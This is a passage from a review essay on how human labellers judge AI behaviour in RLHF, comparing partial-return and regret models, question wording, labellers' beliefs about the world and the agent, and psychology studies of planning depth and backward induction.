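A practical training scheme has to work on tasks whose rewards nobody has written down. To test this, the team trained new groups of 10 in the delivery game, then moved them to a game about a spaceship travelling to Earth. In the spaceship game, an ordinary move has a reward of −5, crossing an asteroid field −15, and collecting a gold nugget +3.

Training in partial return carried over well, with agreement of 86%, against 60% in the control group. Training in regret did not carry over. Agreement in that group was 0.3 points lower than in the control group, and loss was slightly worse.

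Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. People rated how difficult it was to focus from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), and the average was 2.4 after regret training and 1.2 after partial return training. They also rated their skill at the calculation lower after regret training, at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 after partial return training. Both differences were significant at the 0.05 level, and neither appeared when people stayed in the delivery game.

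But a score of 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale, and the lower skill ratings suggest a simpler reason, which is that regret was harder to judge in the new game. Adding up a score works the same way in any game, but finding the biggest possible final score means finding the best route, and the new game has a new map and new prices. There was also little room for improvement, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note. The control group already matched regret on 72.9% of pairs, and even in the game where people had practised, regret training only brought them to 75.4%. A break between the training and the new game would help to separate the effects of tiredness and difficulty.

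The learner found near-optimal behaviour more often from the regret group's choices than from the control group's, even though the regret group's choices fitted regret no better. Each group had only 10 people, so this is weak evidence that the training helped.

### Changing only the question

Rewording the question is the cheapest intervention. Three groups of nine people learned the game in the same way and compared the same pairs, and only the question differed:

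- The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"
- The partial return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- The regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers picked the last two by voting on shortlists of their own suggestions.

Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return from 54.8% to 65.2%, about half the gain from training. Asking about decision-making had no detectable effect. Agreement with regret fell by about one percentage point, and the slight improvement in loss was far from significant. The regret group's choices also fitted partial return slightly better than the control group's. A small improvement under both rules looks more like a difference in care or understanding than a move towards regret. The team excluded 33 of the 60 people it recruited for this experiment, so such differences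 between groups would not be surprising.

Whichever question people answered, the change in state value still seemed to influence their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this by eye from plots of the choices in all three groups. Even people asked which path had better immediate outcomes tended to favour the path that improved the van's prospects. They may have found it hard to ignore the destination, or they may have counted getting closer to it as an immediate outcome. One of the rejected wordings, "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?", would have made that second interpretation less likely.

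### When outcomes are random

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the delivery map to separate judgements of decisions from judgements of prospects. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one, chosen at random, at no cost. Taking a tunnel is a good gamble far from the destination and a bad one close to it. If a van near the destination takes a tunnel and happens to come out even closer, the move looks good when measured by the change in expected return, because that includes the lucky landing, but is a mistake when measured by regret.

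Three groups of 10 compared paths on this map. The control group again said which path they preferred, and the regret group again said which reflected better decision-making. The third group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", a wording meant to draw attention to both the rewards in the clip and where the van ends up.

Neither new question moved people significantly towards its intended rule, and agreement with regret fell by almost 5 points in the group that was supposed to follow it. The question aimed at expected return significantly shifted people towards regret instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report this result as p < 0.05 in one place and p < 0.01 in another. People may have read "prefer to start with" as a request to choose an opening move, which is a question about decisions. The result may also be due to chance. The two rules give a clip the same score unless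 the van enters a tunnel, so a shift towards one will usually be a shift towards the other, and the loss did fall under both. With several tests on small groups, the shift towards one rule could easily reach significance while the shift towards the other did not.

The control group's choices matched the change in expected return on 67.8% of pairs and regret on 65.9%, a difference of fewer than 10 choices out of at most 500. Psychologists have found that people often judge a decision by how it turned out, but this experiment is too small to show whether labellers do so when they compare clips.

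### What people do without steering

In all four control groups in the games without chance, people's choices matched regret more often than partial return. The gap was 7 points in the display experiment and between 13 and 15 points in the other three. The spaceship game is the most useful addition to the earlier evidence because it has different prices and a different map, and its control group answered a neutral question. Asteroid fields can also make a short route expensive, so data from this game could in principle separate forecasting from a simple preference for routes that get closer to the goal. The published analysis does not include this comparison.

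Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make a stronger claim about the spaceship game, that regret fitted the control group's choices better than partial return fitted the choices of people trained in it. If so, people follow regret without training more closely than they follow partial return after training. The loss supports this claim, but the agreement figures contradict it. Agreement with regret was 73% for the untrained people, while agreement with partial return was 86% for the trained people.

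The loss is a poor basis for this comparison because it depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as on who follows which rule. Two paths with equal partial returns add 0.69 to the loss whatever people answer. Small gaps also raise the loss. The largest scale factor that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried was about 0.1 by their formula, so a path that is ahead by 5 gets a predicted probability of only about 0.62, even if people choose it every time. Regret gaps tend to be larger, since a van that drives the wrong way loses points for the move and also has to come back. The comparison within each control group avoids most of these problems and supports the more modest conclusion that people given no instruction lean towards regret.

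### Describing choices and prescribing them

A descriptive choice model is meant to capture how people already choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take a prescriptive approach, in which the designer picks a rule and gets people to follow it. They stress that the aim is to change only how people turn what they want into an answer, not what they want.

One argument for doing this is that no simple rule will describe people perfectly, so some mismatch will remain unless people's judgements change to fit the rule. A designer may also have good reasons to want a particular rule. Partial return, for instance, requires no forecasts from the labeller, so someone who wrongly believes that a gate leads to the goal can still count the rewards inside a clip correctly. And every interface has to ask people something. In early RLHF experiments, designers already steered people by telling them to judge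 only the events they saw in the clip.

The case against asking about immediate outcomes is strongest when the labeller knows something that the learner doesn't. A person may see that a robot is about to fall, but answering a question about immediate outcomes means ignoring that. Steering people towards regret keeps that information, but it was difficult in these experiments, and people's preferences were already close to what regret predicts. On this evidence, a designer who wants to use regret would lose little by asking a neutral question.

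Whether steering is legitimate also depends on why the designer is consulting people. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers. They may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, provide independent evidence about some fact or about a community's views, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Detailed instructions suit the first role but can defeat the purpose of the third. Coyne counts training by worked examples among the practices that suppress the independence this authority depends on. Teaching people a choice rule interferes less than teaching them what to value, so the objection is weaker here, provided that designers can teach the rule without also teaching values.

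If a new question changes people's choices in ordinary labelling, the designer cannot tell whether people are now using a different rule or pursuing a different goal, because nobody knows the rewards. In the delivery game, the researchers can tell because they set the rewards and can check the answers against them.

Even a neutral question may affect people's preferences, since they may form them while answering. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a genuine preference should stay the same between equivalent wordings. The questions about immediate outcomes and decision-making are not equivalent, so different answers to them do not mean that people lack stable preferences. After training, consistent answers alone would be weak evidence of a genuine preference, since people who have learned a formula can give the same answer every time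 without caring about it. A better test would ask the same people about the same pairs in two equivalent wordings, such as "Which path do you prefer?" and "Which path do you like better?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked each subject only one version of the question.

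## Changing what people believe will happen next

Everyone in the delivery game learned the same true rules, so the results can't show how two people choose when they share a goal but expect different futures. An experiment can test this by changing only what people believe. The change should affect the choices of labellers who look ahead, but not of those who only add up the rewards they can see in a clip.

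Suppose a labeller watches two clips of a car on a mountain road and picks the slower drive. They may think the road is icy and any car could slide off it. They may think the road is fine but this car drives badly. Or they may think neither drive was dangerous, but expect the car to learn from their answer and want it to learn to slow down. The first is a belief about how the world works, the second about how the agent will act, and the third about how the label will change the agent.

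Beliefs about the world and about the agent enter the value of a state in different places:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \left[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s') \right]$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the chance that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that this action leads to state $s'$. A labeller who is wrong about either will misjudge the state's value even if the rewards $r$ are exactly what they want. The formula does not include the label's effect on the agent. A labeller who considers this effect compares the agents that their possible answers would produce. They pick the answer $\ell$ with the highest expected value of $V^{\pi_\ell}(s_0)$, where $\pi_\ell$ is the policy they expect the agent to have after learning from $\ell$. The belief-based model is close to this because it includes the agent after training, but it assumes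 that agent will be the same whatever the labeller answers.

### How the world works

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, argue that a learner can mistake a person's false belief for a preference. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it is right to skip a living room that has one. An owner who doesn't know about the problem will rate the robot poorly for leaving the room dirty. Gong and Zhang tested the idea in a simulation and with people, and the two tests support different conclusions.

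In the simulation, a robot moved around a 7-by-7 grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. Artificial raters judged its routes while holding false beliefs about the controls, for example that "up" and "down" were swapped. A learner that assumed the raters understood the controls inferred rewards that pointed the wrong way. But Gong and Zhang programmed the raters to judge by their false beliefs, so the result shows how much damage such beliefs could do, not whether they influence human ratings.

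For the human test, Gong and Zhang recruited 20 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each of two robots and kept 12 per robot after checks. The robots fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella kept a robot dry but could make it spill the coffee. One group rated a humanoid robot, and the other rated a wheeled machine doing the same things. Before they saw either robot at work, people answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

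| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

The robot's appearance led people to expect more spilling from the humanoid, although Gong and Zhang had made it the less likely of the two to spill. Appearance also changed what people wanted, slightly more than it changed what they expected, so the experiment can't show that beliefs alone changed the ratings.

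The ratings are mixed evidence that people expected the umbrella to make the humanoid spill the coffee. People gave the humanoid low ratings for carrying an umbrella on a sunny day, which would fit a belief that it was risking the coffee for no benefit. But they also gave it low ratings for going out in the rain without one. A stronger belief in spills should have made them more forgiving of that choice, so these low ratings probably reflect concern about the robot getting wet.

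*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a much better test, a randomised trial with 211 people, most of them undergraduates at Arizona State University. Participants helped plan routes for Elfie, an elf who wants to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. The best route is a short one along the cliff edges if the ground is firm, and a longer one away from them if it is slippery.

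The researchers first showed everyone both dry grass and ice, then randomly assigned each person to one of the two. They asked how likely Elfie was to slip there and asked each person to draw some routes. These responses let them adjust for how cautious people were to begin with. They then randomly gave each person one of two messages. One said the ground was stable and Elfie would not slip at an edge. The other said the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Both said she was always safe away from the edges, and the goal stayed the same.

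People then gave three kinds of feedback, with five scored rounds of each. They chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and stopped Elfie's plan partway by placing obstacles that forced her to replan. Shaheen and colleagues scored every answer by how close the resulting route was to the best route for slippery ground and how far it was from the best route for firm ground. People never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't revise their beliefs by watching her slip or stay upright.

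The researchers also estimated how much of the message's effect passed through people's stated beliefs. They multiplied the message's effect on perceived slip risk by the relationship between perceived risk and feedback. The table shows the effect of the danger message compared with the safe one, in standard deviations. The total adds the part that passed through perceived risk to the part that did not:

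| Scenery | Rise in perceived slip risk | Total shift towards cautious routes | Part of that shift through perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.59 |
| Ice | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.33 |

The total effect is large, and the messages must have caused it because they were assigned at random. It is a little less certain that they worked by changing beliefs. Perceived risk accounts for just over half of the shift on grass and a third on ice. Some of the rest may reflect beliefs that a single five-point question missed. But the messages also differed in tone. One opened with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!", which is as much advice on how to choose as information about the ground. Shaheen and colleagues tried to describe the ground without telling people which route to take, and these openings partly undo that precaution.

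The part of the effect that passed through perceived risk is also not fully experimental, because the researchers assigned the messages at random but not the beliefs people formed after reading them. Someone nervous by temperament may both rate the edge as more dangerous and pick the longer route. Adjusting for earlier answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. Asking people for corrections instead of comparisons is therefore unlikely to remove the influence of false beliefs, although the trial could have missed a modest difference.

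The main limitation in applying this trial to labellers who compare recorded clips is that its participants judged plans. A plan has no outcome yet, so anyone who judges it has to forecast. A clip of Elfie walking safely along the edge would show that she didn't fall, and a labeller who adds up what happened could ignore how slippery the ground was. Both plans also ended at the cookie, so the danger lay along the route, not after it. The trial shows that people use their beliefs about the world when they have to predict, but not that they go on to predict what happens after the end of a clip they have watched. Giving the same two messages to people who watch identical recordings would test whether they do.

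The difference between the two messages was also extreme. In the model that Shaheen and colleagues used to calculate the best routes, a fall deducts 100 points, a step deducts 1, and Elfie slips towards the hole one time in three on a slippery edge. One step along such an edge therefore has an expected loss of about 33 points, enough to justify a very long detour. The researchers acknowledge that misunderstandings outside the laboratory are often subtler and may affect feedback less.

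### How the agent will act

A belief about the agent can reverse a preference just as easily. Suppose two labellers agree that a fast drive is worth 2 points more than a cautious one and that a crash subtracts 50 points. The first expects the car to crash on 1 fast drive in 100, so she subtracts half a point for the risk and still chooses the fast drive with a probability of 0.82 under the logistic choice rule. The second expects 1 crash in 10, so she subtracts 5 points, and the probability falls to 0.05.

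Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people behave this way. Their paper, first released in 2025 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, also includes mathematical and simulated results on which beliefs labellers ought to hold. In the experiment, one group watched a video of a car driving safely, another watched a video of unsafe driving that included a crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of drives, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. The researchers recruited 259 people, kept 146 after exclusions, and trimmed the groups to 46 people each.

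People who had seen the unsafe driving leaned further towards the cautious drives than people who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen person from the first group would be more cautious than one from the second about 65% of the time. The p-value is about what we would expect for an effect this large if the analysis counts each person once, which the delivery-game tests did not do.

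Neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video, but the groups were too small to show that the videos had no effect. If the no-video group lay exactly halfway between the other two, a test with 46 people per group would detect its difference from either of them only about one time in four. The result leaves open whether the crash made people more cautious, the safe driving made them bolder, or both. This matters because labellers usually start without a video, and the study doesn't show that their starting beliefs are either too trusting or too suspicious.

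A more serious concern is that Dandekar and colleagues analysed only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence. This may have removed guesses, but people rated their confidence after watching the videos, so the videos could have affected which answers were analysed. For example, someone might pick the cautious drive in 8 of the 15 pairs and the fast one in 7, whichever video they see. If they are extremely confident about 4 answers of each kind after the safe video, half of their analysed answers are cautious. If they are extremely confident about 6 cautious answers and 2 fast ones after the crash video, the share rises to three quarters, even though their choices are the same.

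Such a change in confidence would still be an effect of the video, but a learner that receives only the choices could not distinguish these two sets of answers. Analyzing all the answers would show how much the videos changed the labels a learner uses.

The exclusions raise a similar question, since they removed 113 of the 259 recruits. The three groups that remained must have been fairly close in size, because trimming each to 46 people removed only 8 more. But the exclusions could still have left different kinds of people in each group.

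To check that the videos had changed beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues asked people to describe the car in their own words and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 rate the answers. Asking for free text avoids suggesting an answer, but someone who writes that the car drives dangerously may only be describing the video they just watched, without expecting the car to drive the same way in the later clips. Asking directly how often the car would crash on the roads in those clips would give the researchers a number to compare with each person's choices.

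Watching a crash may also make people more cautious about driving in general, so that they prefer slow drives by any car, or by a human. Even a perfect measure of belief would not rule this out. Dandekar and colleagues also asked people how willing they would be to ride in the car, but a frightened person and a person with a low opinion of this particular car would both refuse. Showing a crash by a different car would separate the two explanations better. If people became just as cautious, the crash itself would be enough to explain the result, without any change in their beliefs about the car they were judging.

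The study therefore suggests that labellers take the agent's abilities into account. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on beliefs about the world, where Shaheen and colleagues had more participants, found a much larger effect, and did not filter the answers by confidence. The study also doesn't settle whether people imagine the current agent or the agent after further training, because a video shows only how the car drives now. A labeller who has seen a crash may expect training to fix the problem, and would then have no reason to penalise the faster drive.

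### What the label will do

People who know that a machine will learn from their answers can use those answers to teach it. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have studied this in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down offers they find unfair.

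In the first experiment of *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told about half of them that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the others did (p = 0.01), but treated fair offers no differently.

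People training an AI could have rejected unfair offers to earn more later, since an AI that learned to make fair offers would pay them more. The second experiment therefore added a group whose AI would make offers only to other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves (p = 0.69), and both groups rejected more than people who weren't training an AI (p < 0.001 for each). Personal profit doesn't seem to explain the extra rejections.

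Rejecting an offer cost people very little. The bonus was 5% of the player's earnings from one randomly drawn round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less willing to teach an AI fairness when it costs them more. They also didn't tell people how the AI would learn. Some may have expected it to copy their rejections, and others may have expected it to learn which offers they would accept. The experiments therefore changed whether people thought their choices had a consequence without controlling which consequence they expected.

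The same team reported five studies with the game in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). People again changed their behaviour when their choices trained an AI, and the change continued after the training stopped. People who reject an offer only to teach the AI have no reason to keep doing so once it stops learning, so the lasting change looks more like a habit, or a standard of fairness that the training had brought to mind.

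Kool's explanation has changed. When TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, described the early results, he thought people were giving up money now to gain more in the next session. He later said in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a WashU news article on the 2024 studies, that people might not be thinking about future consequences at all. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

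In a follow-up that tested the two explanations against each other, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some people that the AI would learn to respond to proposals, including ones they would make themselves in a later session. This reverses the incentive, because someone who accepts $2 out of $10 gains $2 now and teaches the AI to accept such splits later, when they can propose one and keep $8. Rejecting the offer loses them money both times. Across three experiments, people training the AI still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

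That rules out careful planning for personal gain, at least as the main motive. People may still be looking ahead, because someone who wants AI systems to insist on fair treatment would reject the same offers on purpose. When a person means a rejection as a lesson, it is good evidence of how they want the AI to behave, possibly better evidence than the choices they make when nothing is learning from them. A rejection out of habit or anger is mainly evidence of how they feel about that offer.

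Responding to offers for money is very different from comparing clips, but labellers in RLHF generally know that their answers will train a system, so the same motive could affect their answers. It could also explain the driving result. A labeller who has just watched a car crash may choose the cautious drive to teach the car to slow down, without believing that the faster drive in the clip was a mistake.

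An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing each person either the safe or the unsafe video, then telling half of each group that their answers will train the car and the other half that the car will never change. If the unsafe video makes people more cautious only when they are told the car can still learn, they are using their answers to teach it. If it does so equally in both halves, the remaining explanations are a low opinion of the car or a general fear of fast driving.

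## How far ahead people look when they plan

A labeller needs only an opinion about the last state to judge by bootstrapped return, but to judge by regret or change in expected return, they need to be able to find the best route or have a good substitute for finding it. Psychologists and economists have measured how well people find the best route, but nearly always when those people were choosing for themselves.

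### Planning or repeating what worked

A person can seem to look ahead when they are only repeating actions that paid off before. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a two-step task that separates planning ahead from repeating rewarded actions (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). On each of 201 trials, a person chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its usual coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's usual screen 30% of the time. The screen offered two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

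Trials in which an unusual transition ends in a win help distinguish planners from people who repeat what worked. Suppose the left symbol leads to green 70% of the time and the right symbol leads to blue 70% of the time. Someone picks left, lands on blue by chance and wins. A person who repeats what worked will pick left again. A planner will switch to the right symbol, because it is more likely to lead back to blue. If the win raises the planner's estimate of the blue screen by 10 cents, the right symbol gains 7 cents in value and the left symbol gains 3.

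The 17 participants combined planning with repeating rewarded choices. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice (p < 0.00000001), but the effect depended on whether the transition had been the usual one (p < 0.00005), which repetition alone can't explain. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies, the median weight was 39% on planning and 61% on repetition. People varied a good deal, and only 10 of the 17 individually showed reliable evidence of planning.

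The 39% is a weight used to combine two sets of values, not the share of trials on which people planned. It is also a poor guide to what people can do when planning earns them more reward, because the original task gave them little incentive to plan, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes.

Values learned through repetition still carry information about the future. A chess player who has won many games after capturing a queen will like a clip that ends with a queen captured, even if they don't calculate any moves. Their liking reflects what usually followed, and it can serve as $V(s_T)$ in the bootstrapped return just as well as a calculated value can. Learned and calculated values respond differently when something changes. If a planner hears that the bridge ahead has collapsed, the road to it loses its value at once, whereas a value built up by repetition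 falls only after some bad trips. In the trial with Elfie the elf, one message about slippery ground changed people's answers straight away, so they can't have been relying on past rewards alone.

### Branches that people don't explore

The two-step task requires very little foresight. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers a harder task. The volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys, and every move brought a known gain or loss. On each trial they had to make between two and eight moves and collect as much as they could. Eight moves allow 256 sequences. The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group.

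A model that searched every sequence to the end matched 77% of people's choices. Huys and colleagues then let the search stop early, with one probability after a large loss and another after any other move. The estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss for 40 of the 46 people. When they also added an attraction to boxes that had usually turned out well, the model matched 91% of choices.

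This pruning saves effort, but it led to worse results in two of the groups, where the best sequence often went through the large loss to reach a larger gain. People in those groups pruned about as much as people in the group where pruning did no harm. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex rather than a calculated way to save effort. People who reported a greater number of mild symptoms of depression also pruned more, so labellers may differ in how often they prune.

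A learner could easily mistake pruning for a preference. Suppose a sequence has a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140, for a total of +40. A person who prunes at the loss ignores the later gain and values the sequence at −100. If the learner assumes the person considered both outcomes and fixes the gain's value at 140, it will infer that the loss counts as −240. Huys and colleagues tested for this confusion by fitting a model in which losses could count more than gains. Losses did count about 1.4 times as much, but there was still evidence of pruning. A learner can run this check only if it has the payoffs.

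People in the experiment also made the opposite mistake. In one box, the first key lost 20 but led to a box where the next move could earn 140, while the second key gained 20. With at least two moves left, people correctly accepted the small loss 90% of the time. With only one move left, they could not collect the 140, yet they still pressed the first key on about 40% of these trials. They seem to have valued the box it led to for what usually came next.

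Labellers might do the same with clips that stop at a promising place. If so, telling them that the task ends with the clip would not fully stop them from considering what would happen next. This would be a problem for anyone trying to get judgements based only on partial return by rewording the question.

### How many moves ahead

Board games let people plan much further ahead than either of these tasks. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a version of tic-tac-toe on a 4-by-9 board, where the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. Its model of a human player scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, though it sometimes fails to count one. It then explores the most promising continuations and drops those that look poor. In games between 40 people, the model predicted 41% of moves, far more than random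 guessing would.

The model estimates planning depth, defined as the length of the best line of play it finds. For most players, this was four to six moves, only two or three of which were their own because the two players alternate.

Even this estimate is probably too high. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that players' own accounts and earlier studies suggest smaller numbers. Their model often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing, and a version that stops sooner gives lower estimates. Players also plan the later moves in a line more loosely than the first few.

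The evidence that people plan further ahead with practice is more reliable than the estimate of how many moves ahead they look. Thirty people played over five sessions, and their estimated planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. Over the same period they gained 90 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, depth grew by a little under one move between games 1–20 and games 81–100.

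Another 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their estimated planning depth was roughly 0.6 moves greater with 20 seconds than with 5, but they didn't play any better. Judging by the model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit.

Labellers are usually closer to the novices in these experiments than to the experts. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, published in July 2026, argues that people think quickly and shallowly about a game they are meeting for the first time. It contrasts a model called the Intuitive Gamer with an expert model, based on van Opheusden and colleagues' work, that searches about five moves deep and evaluates positions in a more sophisticated way.

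But people can look further ahead when a problem requires it. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), participants collected gems in problems that required a minimum planning depth of between one and eight. At every level, a planner with exactly the required depth best matched their first attempts. Planning depth therefore depends partly on the problem, so the depth measured in one game shouldn't be used as a fixed limit for labellers.

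Looking ahead takes time and effort, so a sensible planner looks where it is most likely to change the decision. Experimenters can observe where people look by hiding the rewards on a map until a person clicks to reveal them, with a three-second delay per click. People then mostly explore the path that looks best so far. In one such task, they did so on about 82% of clicks, compared with 52% for random clicking. When the large rewards and penalties lie at the far end of each path, people tend to start there and work backwards. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) makes a similar argument based on how long chess players think about their moves.

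A labeller who is paid per comparison may sensibly plan very little. If one robot has fallen over and the other is walking, the next ten steps are unlikely to change the answer. More thought helps when the comparison is close, but the labeller gains nothing personally from getting it right.

The size of each step in a plan also matters. A simulated robot may take many actions every second, so six actions might cover only a moment. Anyone who judges a clip of that robot by where it leads must be thinking in larger steps, such as reaching the door or getting up after a fall.

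### Predictions stored in advance

People could also avoid most of the search by remembering where each place tends to lead. The technical name for this is the successor representation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* sets out the arithmetic, which splits the value of a state into two parts:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s, s')\, R^{\pi}(s')$$

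$M^{\pi}(s, s')$ is the expected number of visits to state $s'$ after starting from $s$ and following policy $\pi$, with later visits counting for less. $R^{\pi}(s')$ is the average reward per visit to $s'$. To estimate the value of $s$, a person who has stored the expected visit counts only needs to multiply each one by the current reward for that state and add up the results.

This shortcut handles some changes well and others badly. Suppose a red door leads to a hall and then to a kitchen with $10 in it, and a blue door leads to a staircase and then to an attic with $1. People learn to prefer the red door. The experimenter then makes one of two changes. Either the money in the kitchen and the attic changes places, or the hall now leads to the attic and the staircase to the kitchen. In both cases people learn about the change by starting from the hall or the staircase, so they never go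 through the doors again before making their choice. The blue door is now the better one after either change:

| How the person chooses | After the money moves | After the routes change |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what paid off at the doors | Red | Red |
| Uses stored visits | Blue | Red |
| Searches the new map | Blue | Blue |

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment with this structure, using sequences of three stimuli instead of doors and rooms. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, report two behavioural studies in which people adapted better to changes in the rewards than to changes in the sequence of events. This matches the pattern in the middle row and suggests that stored predictions account for some of what looks like planning.

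Knox and colleagues used the same method to let their learner estimate regret quickly. If people do something similar, a labeller can have a rough idea of the future value of every place on a familiar map without searching. The practice runs in the delivery game would have given subjects a chance to build up this knowledge.

Stored predictions cause a problem for anyone who changes the task between labelling sessions. People should adjust fairly quickly when told that coins are now worth more. But when told that a road has closed, they may not fully update their judgements of places several steps before the closure, even if they could answer correctly when asked about the road itself. Their choices would then reflect their earlier belief that the road was open.

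The visits stored in $M^{\pi}$ depend on the policy $\pi$, so a labeller who has spent an afternoon watching a clumsy robot may have stored where that robot tends to end up. Values computed from these visits would suit the belief-based model better than regret, which needs the visits of an ideal agent. Momennejad and colleagues' participants learned sequences for their own use, so it is an open question whether people store such predictions about a machine they are watching.

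### Failing to reason back from the end

Economists have a stricter test of planning, which is whether people use backward induction. This means working out what will happen at the last step, using that to decide the step before, and so on back to the present. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, tested this with a three-round bargaining game in which players divide a sum that changes each round.

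Suppose two players take turns proposing how to split $5 over three rounds, and the sum halves each time an offer is rejected. In the last round, the first player proposes again and can keep almost all of the remaining $1.25. In the second round, the second player must therefore offer the first player $1.25 of the $2.50, and keeps $1.25. The first player should foresee this and open by offering $1.25, since the second player can't expect to do better by refusing. An equal split would give each player $2.50.

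The working-paper version of *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* gives $1.25 and $2.50 as the same two reference points, and reports three average offers:

| Who received the offer | Average offer |
|---|---|
| Another person | $2.11 |
| A computer player known to reason perfectly | $1.84 |
| The same kind of computer player, after instruction in backward induction | $1.22 |

People have little reason to be fair to a computer, so the 27-cent drop between the first two rows roughly measures the effect of fairness. Teaching people how to reason backwards produced a further drop of 62 cents, more than twice as large. Johnson and colleagues also recorded which sums of money people looked at on the screen. Without instruction, people didn't look at the later rounds in the right order or for long enough to have reasoned backwards.

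Trained subjects learned the method quickly, so they could do the calculation but hadn't thought to start from the last round. Labellers may need a similar prompt, although results from the delivery game suggest it would help them less. A map has many routes to compare, while a bargaining game has only one sum per round, and training people to find the best possible score on a map raised their agreement with regret by only about 7 points.

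In bargaining, a player must also predict how somebody else will reason. Bone, Hey and Suckling (*Do People Plan?*, 2006) removed that difficulty in part of their experiment by having the same person make both the first and the later decision. Over half the participants still didn't appear to plan ahead, and they didn't improve with experience. The result was the same when a different player made the later decision.

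Unusual tastes can't easily explain this failure, because Bone and colleagues built the test on dominance, the principle that people should prefer an option that is better whatever their attitude to risk. In earlier experiments, researchers had to make assumptions about what people wanted before they could judge whether those people had planned.

People can fail such a test by treating their own future choice as a matter of luck. Suppose that going left leads to a later choice between $10 and nothing, while going right leads to a later choice between $6 and $5. A planner knows that they will take the $10, so they go left. Someone who averages the payoffs gets $5.00 for left and $5.50 for right, so they go right. A labeller who judged states this way would give each one the value it has for an agent that acts at random, which could be far from $V^*$ even if the labeller could see every reward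 and every route.

The problem persists when the stakes are higher. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022; journal version March 2026) examines more than 40 years of the American game show *The Price Is Right*. In every episode, contestants take turns in a game that they could solve by backward induction, with all the relevant information in view.

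These results conflict less with the psychological findings than the papers' titles suggest, because the two fields set different standards for planning. Daw and colleagues looked for any sign that people used the structure of the task, and found one in people who gave planning less than half the weight in their choices. Such people would often fail a test that only accepts fully planned choices. The tasks also differ. Participants in the psychology experiments made hundreds of choices in the same small task, where repetition and stored predictions are useful, but neither helps with backward induction in a new game.

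### Watching somebody else

A labeller watches an agent that has already chosen a route, rather than choosing one themselves, and can't control the agent's next move. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) provides the closest evidence, from a study of how people work out what a moving figure is trying to do.

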